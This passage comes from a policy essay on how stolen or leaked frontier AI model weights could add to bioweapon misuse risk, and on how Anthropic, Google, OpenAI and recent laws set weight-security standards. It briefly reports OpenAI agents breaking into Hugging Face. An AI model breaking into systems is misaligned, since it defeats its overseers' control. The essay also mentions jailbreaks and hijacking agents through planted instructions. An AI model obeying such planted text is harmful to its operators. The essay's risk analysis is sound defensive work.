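| Each attacker has a 0.1% chance of stealing the model | 1.0 | 0.0005 | 0.002 |
| Yearly chance of a leak is 0.05% | 1.0 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

A more capable stolen model makes both kinds of theft worse by the same factor. Doubling the chance of success with the stolen model quadruples the risk theft adds, because the formula includes only the advantage over the next-best route, which grows from half a point to two points. Stealing a withheld model with no free equivalent could therefore be several times worse than stealing one that is slightly ahead of open-weight models.

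If a working jailbreak lets anyone get nearly the same help from the hosted version of a model, stealing the weights adds almost no risk. The Next Web reported that contractors on Anthropic's feedback platforms had unguarded access to models. That access already gave them most of what a stolen copy of the same models would have.

The example also assumes that the stolen model keeps its advantage all year. If open-weight models caught up steadily over six months, the average advantage across the year would be a quarter of its initial value, and both kinds of theft would add a quarter as much risk.

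### The displacement argument

People might turn to theft if developers close the other routes to using a model without safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the document of that name, attributes a version of this argument to Anthropic's appendix on weight security. Anthropic is checking its customers more strictly, moving away from arrangements in which it keeps no record of a customer's data, and making its models harder to copy from their answers. Each measure makes the other routes harder, so stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. This is the blogger's paraphrase, and Anthropic's own emphasis may differ.

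The argument is sound but incomplete. In the formula, closing other routes lowers the chance of success by the next-best route, which increases the advantage of having the stolen model. Closing them may also persuade more people to attempt a theft.

But more attempts only matter if the people making them have some chance of success. Suppose the 0.01% chance in the example arises because one attacker in 100 tries to steal the model, with a 1% chance of managing it. If the other 99 also tried, with the same 1% chance each, direct theft would add 0.005 successes a year, more than the leak. However, the person who was already trying is probably an insider or a gifted hacker. If the other 99 are ordinary people with a 0.01% chance each, the expected number of thefts only rises from 0.01 to 0.02 a year. A hundredfold increase in attempts would then only double the risk from direct theft, to 0.0001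 successes a year.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* uses similar reasoning about a different attack, in which someone hijacks a customer's classifier-exempt AI agent by planting instructions in material it reads. Anthropic thinks this is extremely unlikely to give meaningful help with a biological weapon. Reliable hijacking would provide free computing for ordinary work, so people already have a strong financial motive to work out how to do it, but apparently nobody has done it on a significant scale. This is some evidence that a strong motive doesn't overcome a hard technical barrier, although a successful attacker would have good reason to keep quiet.

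A would-be biological attacker who can no longer get help from Claude would probably try an open-weight model before attempting theft. It is more plausible that rival companies, criminal groups and states would turn to theft when blocked. Defences against distillation mainly frustrate organisations that want to reproduce the model's abilities, and these organisations may have the money and staff to attempt a theft instead. If their attempts doubled the yearly chance of a leak from 2% to 4%, this would add 0.002 successes a year by individuals, but such thieves would probably keep the model to themselves.

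The blogger lists two other trends that Anthropic expects to make weights harder to protect, and these worry me more when the thief is an individual. Anthropic keeps adding computing capacity from suppliers whose security varies, which gives a thief more places to attack, and AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences are maturing. Both trends increase an attacker's means. If AI raised the 99 ordinary people's chance of a successful theft from 0.01% to 1%, their motives would matter a great deal, and the displacement argument would apply to them too.

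### Marginal and absolute risk

Good safeguards usually reduce the total risk, even though the displacement argument implies that they increase the risk theft adds. In the example, if developers halve the chance of success by the next-best route, from 1.0% to 0.5%, theft adds twice as much as before, but the total number of successes, including those from theft, falls from about 1.002 a year to about 0.504.

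To cancel out that improvement, theft would have to add half a success a year. The stolen model now raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point, so half of all would-be attackers would have to steal it themselves. Even a leak every year wouldn't be enough, because at most 20% of the attackers could use the model, which would add only 0.2 successes a year.

The marginal risk of theft is the risk that theft adds, and the absolute risk is the total risk from all routes. They can move in opposite directions. In the jailbreak row of the table, the marginal risk is almost zero, while the absolute risk is about 50% higher than in the original example. A developer that reported only the marginal risk could make a serious failure of its safeguards look like an improvement in its weight security.

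A developer deciding how much to spend on guarding its weights needs to know the marginal risk of theft, since better guarding can't remove more risk than that. A government deciding how much to spend on detecting outbreaks needs to know the absolute risk instead, because a virus is equally dangerous whichever model helped make it. thezvi likes that Anthropic's August report covers both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk given that other developers exist.

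Calculating marginal risk can also make it seem that no developer is responsible. Suppose two developers have equally capable models and thieves leak both in the same week. Given either leak, the other adds almost nothing, so each developer could honestly say that its own leak made no difference, even though the two together left attackers much better equipped. The calculation for one model is a fair guide to policy only if somebody also does it for all the models together.

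### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses averages, but attackers differ in ways that affect several inputs at once. For example, people who succeed in the laboratory are probably unusually able or determined, so Righetti raised their estimated chance of operational success above that of the general population. Similarly, if the 20% of attackers who can run a leaked model are also the ones who gain most from it, the leak adds more risk than the example suggests.

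Persistence matters in the same way. Williams and colleagues surveyed experts and superforecasters, who thought that only about 15% of lone attackers would keep going for six months. But Righetti calculated from their answers that people who lasted at least that long would account for about 85% of the successes among science graduates. A private copy that nobody can switch off would be most valuable to those few people, and an average over everybody who spends a month on the idea would understate their gain.

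*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends that evaluators report uplift separately for each type of user. Lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment to turn that information into a working capability. For theft, this would mean calculating the added risk separately for novices, trained biologists and other types of user, then adding up the results.

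**Correlated attempts.** The leak adds an average of 0.002 successes a year, but this risk is concentrated in the one year in 50 when a leak happens. In that year, 20 attackers get the model at once, adding 0.1 expected successes. The average would be the same if the risk were spread evenly, but a society that can cope with one attack may not cope with several together.

A leak could also attract new attackers. Righetti notes that terrorism comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and individuals with no group connections carried out many of them. If news of a leak doubled the number of would-be attackers that year from 100 to 200, the leak would add 1.2 successes instead of 0.1. Newcomers who didn't use the stolen model would account for about two thirds of the added successes. This effect is uncertain. COVID-19 doesn't seem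 to have made ISIS or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons, though lone attackers may react differently.

Righetti found a similar interaction between ability and intent. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only science graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their intent rises to one person per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. Changing one input at a time, as the table above does, misses effects like this.

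The number of attackers is hard to know, because police and intelligence agencies don't publicise every plot and may never learn of people who give up early. Righetti gives the example of ricin, a poison, for which there have been about eight public incidents in the United States this century. Some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it, which is over 30 times the public rate. Correcting an error of that size would multiply the expected harm by 30. It wouldn't change the comparison between a leak and direct theft, or the share of the total risk that comes from theft, because the number of attackers cancels out of both.

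Some analysts avoid numbers for this reason. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) also breaks down the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, but rates the effect of AI on each part with phrases such as "highly likely" and "realistic possibility". These phrases better reflect how little anyone knows. But we can't multiply them together, so we can't use them to work out whether a leak matters twice or forty times as much as direct theft.

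**Rare extreme harms.** An average harm per success doesn't show the small chance of a far worse outcome. Righetti compared several estimates of how many people an epidemic of this kind would kill, and most of the averages were between 1 million and 4.5 million. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers those averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. In a further scenario where AI also helps people find more dangerous viruses, the annual chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year.

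The estimate also depends on the type of average used. Righetti's "expected deaths" are the medians of many simulations, but expected harm is strictly the mean, which gives the worst cases their full weight. Multiplying the 0.15% annual chance by 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 a year, nearly twice the median of 2,000. If the simulated results followed a log-normal distribution, as products of uncertain numbers often do, Righetti's 90% range of 146 to 35,000 deaths would imply a mean about four times the median.

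Forecasters disagree most about the most extreme outcomes. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares forecasts of the danger from engineered pandemics, whoever causes them, in a coming period of heightened risk. The superforecasters' estimates imply that such pandemics would kill an average of 0.0041% of people a year, and the domain experts' imply 0.0460%, about eleven times as many. The chance that a pandemic kills everyone, which the experts put at 0.0228% a year, accounts for about half of their figure but only about a twentieth of the superforecasters'.

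If the experts are right, the most important effect of a stolen model might be a tiny change in the chance of the worst outcome, which no trial could detect. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that developers rely so much on uplift studies because there are no reliable risk estimates for such rare events. Developers still have to judge how much protection a given level of uplift calls for.

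## How developers set security standards for weights

Many AI developers publish policies that link a model's dangerous abilities to the measures they will take in response. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve such policies in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A developer's standard for weight security depends largely on which attackers it wants to stop, because stopping a state takes far more money than stopping an amateur, and researchers lose far more time to restrictions.

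### Anthropic's recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out capability thresholds, what Anthropic plans to do at each one, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons.

A model crosses the first threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic recommends that the developer then make a strong argument that neither its products nor theft of the weights will make individuals and fairly small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For the weights, Anthropic thinks this will probably take "precautions against opportunistic theft". Its only example is central control over third-party applications and software updates. That would help against attacks on software the victim has failed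 to update, one of the methods RAND's experts rated most likely to succeed for lone attackers.

A model crosses the second threshold if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons at least as destructive as COVID-19. Anthropic has in mind a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, but without the model would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. For models that cross this threshold, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the level meant to stop leading state groups. The team's budget puts it between the crime syndicates and those state groups in RAND's framework.

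Anthropic adds that the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers who haven't accepted credible safety rules. If a rival company or state accepted such rules and others could trust it to follow them, developers could worry less about theft by that rival, and the recommended security level might fall even though the model was just as dangerous.

These are recommendations for the industry. Anthropic doesn't commit to following them unilaterally, and it doesn't promise SL4. For the first threshold, it plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, which it calls ASL-3. For the second, it plans to apply protections at least that strong to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to a new weapon.

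### From the ASL-3 standard to the current policy

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. They were meant to make the model harder to misuse and to protect its weights from theft.

The security part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) covered attacks by hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and ordinary employees. It also covered state programmes that attack many targets indiscriminately, but not states that specifically target Anthropic.

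Shortly before the launch, Anthropic excluded more insiders from its security standard. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". An amendment of 14 May 2025 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders, according to Anthropic's version history (Anthropic, 2026). Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had weakened the standard about a week before announcing that the company met it.

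Anthropic defended the change by arguing that the biological scenario it was worried about, in which large numbers of people have a model without safeguards, was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. It also argued that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing the model, so they didn't significantly affect the risk.

The first point is reasonable, but the second does not account for leaks. One employee who publishes the weights can supply any number of users. Suppose 200 insiders have the necessary access and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of leaking the model (both figures are invented). The chance of a leak is then about 0.2% a year. With the other inputs from the earlier example, such leaks would add 0.0002 successful attacks a year, four times as many as direct theft by all 100 would-be attackers.

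Anthropic's October 2024 plans for ASL-3 included temporary access to the weights that a colleague has to approve, research tools that don't expose the weights, and fake weights to catch intruders. These measures would hinder insiders too, but Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders means that it doesn't claim the measures would stop them.

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to pausing if it couldn't put the required protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic then dropped this commitment and turned SL4 into a recommendation for the industry, without lowering any of its existing protections. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This argument about competition is serious, but it has no bearing on whether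 a thief could get the weights.

In May 2026 Anthropic also raised its threshold for new weapons. A model now meets it only if it can replace scarce experts, whereas significant help was enough before. The SL4 recommendation is tied to this threshold, so a model can now be more useful to weapon-makers before that recommendation applies.

The ASL-3 standard does not cover sophisticated insiders, such as an engineer who might leak a model that helps amateurs make known weapons. These insiders become a central concern once a model can automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it. For such models, Anthropic recommends that even malicious employees with the highest levels of access should get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The controls would have to apply to everyone, including the chief executive.

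### Google and OpenAI

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is more explicit about theft by individuals than Anthropic's policy. Google recommends its own "Security Level 2+" for models that could give people with low to medium resources enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to cause severe harm. It reasons that a leak of such a model could be highly damaging, but that the people it would help most are unlikely to be as capable of stealing it as RAND's OC3 attackers.

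SL2+ adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2, such as staff who specialise in insider threats, background checks for people with sensitive access, and a team that looks for intruders around the clock. These measures go beyond what the threat from a lone amateur would justify. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's team, notes that earlier versions of the framework recommended plain SL2, and welcomes the change at a time when insider threats are getting more attention.

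Google also recommends SL2+ for models that greatly help with cyberattacks, though it accepts that states might want to steal them. It thinks automated defences and society's ability to adapt would limit the damage, so higher security probably isn't worth the lost innovation. That is plausible for a released model, but less so for one stolen before release, when few defenders have anything as good.

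Google reserves its higher levels for models that speed up AI research. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 for one that can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI. A thief with enough computing power could use such a model to build much more dangerous ones. Individuals lack that much computing power, so this concern applies mainly to states and large companies.

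Google can apply less security than it recommends if its security matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models. As with the two simultaneous leaks in the previous section, this reasoning can go wrong when everyone uses it, because two developers with weak security could each point to the other. The level of security should depend on what a thief would gain, and another developer's weak security is relevant only if it has already made an equivalent model available.

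OpenAI's policy is harder to compare because it doesn't give a RAND level. Its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. OpenAI won't deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and it requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis on the blog AI Lab Watch, a High rating in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement triggers security controls. Except in AI self-improvement, it also triggers misuse safeguards, but only if OpenAI releases the model externally. The security controls don't depend on external release, which makes sense because a thief can take an unreleased model.

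The same analysis found that OpenAI hadn't yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities, and suggested that it discuss which threats and actors it plans to withstand. The lack of specified responses became pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first Critical rating. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

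By then OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August. In late September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave early guidelines and said a framework to codify them was still in progress. The April 2025 version seems to have still been the latest published in November, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the company's current practices.

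One practice is to train frontier models on computers cut off from the internet. OpenAI introduced this after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so the main purpose is to contain the model. It should also make theft harder, because a thief who reaches such a cluster has no direct way to send a terabyte of weights out of it. It doesn't protect the copies that serve customers, which have to be reachable from outside.

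The table compares the three companies' standards. The entries for Anthropic are its recommendations to the industry.

| Developer | Capability | Weight security | Attackers in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help with known weapons for people with basic training | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Individuals and fairly small teams |
| Anthropic | Replacing scarce experts in developing new weapons | Roughly SL4 | Well-resourced teams, and the strongest plausible attackers outside a safety regime |
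| Anthropic | Automating or dramatically accelerating AI research | Roughly SL4, plus controls on the most privileged insiders | Everyone, including top-tier states |
| Google | Severe harm through weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | SL2+ | Insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers |
| Google | Substantially accelerating AI progress | SL3 | Anyone who could use the model to build stronger ones |
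| Google | Fully automating AI research teams | SL4 | The same, with enough computing power |
| OpenAI | High capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement | Security controls, with no RAND level | Not specified, according to AI Lab Watch |

For a model that could help an amateur make a known weapon, neither Anthropic nor Google recommends security strong enough to stop state attackers. Their recommendations differ most on insiders, whom Google's SL2+ is partly designed to stop.

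### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't tie "adequate" to RAND's levels or any similar scale. To help show that they comply, developers can sign a voluntary code of practice, which requires them to state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, shows what a document that follows the code might look like.

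The code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption applies the substitution argument, and it has the same weakness when a model is worse overall but much better at one dangerous skill. A regulator would therefore need to compare the relevant skills and not just general ability.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how they protect unpublished weights from unauthorised changes or transfer, by insiders or outsiders. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but the law doesn't specify how strong the protection must be.

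California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. Theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, so a developer that discovered a theft before anyone was hurt might not have to report it as a critical safety incident. The rule is poorly suited to leaked weights because a warning would be most useful before anyone used them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

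All three laws therefore leave developers mostly free to choose which attackers to defend against. California's law at least makes published promises enforceable, but not every promise is in the document the law covers. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices meet the Californian and European rules, and Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. So a company could break a promise in its main safety policy without necessarily breaking the law.

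### Whether developers meet their own standards

In late 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably not meeting its own security commitments. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, but it runs its models in data centres belonging to companies such as Amazon and Google. A model's weights can't be more secure than the machines that hold them, and these companies have physical access to those machines. They also have highly skilled staff, and some of them compete with Anthropic in AI. Habryka doubted that Anthropic could stop an espionage team sent by one of its own hosts.

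Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the May 2025 amendment had addressed the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders. Habryka took this to mean that Anthropic counts a cloud provider's employees as insiders and its senior executives as sophisticated insiders.

If so, Clinton can answer the charge of breaking the policy, but the answer makes the policy weaker than it sounds. Most readers would not guess that a promise to stop corporate espionage leaves out the companies best placed to carry it out. However, it is hard to see why Amazon or Google would risk its whole cloud business to steal a customer's model.

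For misuse by individuals, a lone technician is more worrying than the company that employs them. If the hypothetical group of 200 insiders grew to 2,000 by including people at suppliers, and each person was as likely to leak the model as before, the yearly chance of a leak would rise from 0.2% to 2%. Anthropic can screen and monitor its own staff, but has to rely on each supplier to do the same with theirs. It keeps adding suppliers, so the risk from their staff may be growing.

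Outsiders can't settle such disputes with the evidence that companies publish. Anthropic commissions an independent review of its compliance about once a year, but the reviewers check whether it followed its main procedures, not how well these worked. AI Lab Watch suggests that OpenAI publish the results of its security tests, for example by naming an attack that competent testers tried and failed to carry out. Any developer could do this without giving away much, and it would be better evidence than a list of controls.

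Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November 2026 that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said this was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. The number doesn't show how many of the flaws could have helped someone reach the weights, and a company that looks harder will find more. But the flaws existed while Anthropic was already claiming that most attackers would find its weights hard to steal, so it made that claim knowing less about its own security than it does now.

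Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next frontier model from November to January, partly to protect its weights better. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing some third-party software with its own. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Press accounts differ on what Anthropic delayed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general releases. Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). In February, Anthropic gave up its formal commitment to pause, so this delay was voluntary, and the company could choose not to delay a future model.

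### Should individuals or states set the standard?

Anthropic and Google both cite misuse by individuals as a reason for moderate weight security, and other dangers as reasons for anything stronger. Anthropic thinks a jailbreak is more likely than theft to give many people an unguarded model. Google thinks the people who would benefit most from stolen weights are not good at stealing them. On this view, the threat from states justifies the more expensive measures, because states have the skill to steal a model and the computing power to build on it. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months in most cases, and a successful theft could close it at once.

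The opposing view is that knowing who would benefit from a model doesn't help much in predicting who will steal it. Any theft can lead to a leak, which would give the weights to people who couldn't have stolen them. Google acknowledges that a leak could be highly damaging, but it sets the security level partly by what the eventual users could steal themselves. There is a similar problem with Anthropic's first recommendation, in which Anthropic asks developers to show that theft won't make individuals significantly more dangerous, without limiting this to thefts by individuals. Precautions against opportunists wouldn't achieve that aim if a criminal gang stole the weights and published them.

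Defenses against different attackers also overlap. A limit on how fast data can leave a server slows a spy, an extortionist and an angry employee, so a developer that prepares for strong attackers also gets protection from weak ones. RAND's cumulative levels reflect this.

But misuse by individuals doesn't by itself justify state-proof security, because states have strong reasons to keep a stolen model secret. Suppose that states had a 10% chance each year of stealing a model and lost control of one in every 100 copies they stole. They would add only 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a leak. If the 2,000 insiders in the earlier example created a 2% chance, perfect protection against states would prevent about one leak in 20, while perfect protection against those insiders would prevent the rest. Coming close to perfect protection against insiders would probably also cost less,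 since it relies heavily on measures such as requiring shared approval and giving fewer people access.

Those figures are invented, and they would be different if a state were careless with its copies or wanted to cause chaos. Still, judging by who has a motive to share a model, insiders and extortionists are likely to be the main sources of leaks. A developer worried about misuse by individuals therefore has reason to aim for security close to SL3, with particular attention to employees and suppliers. Google's SL2+ comes closer to this than a standard that doesn't cover sophisticated insiders.

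Defenders of moderate security can argue that open-weight models limit the risk a leak would add. This argument doesn't apply to a model that its developer is withholding because it is more dangerous than anything available to the public.
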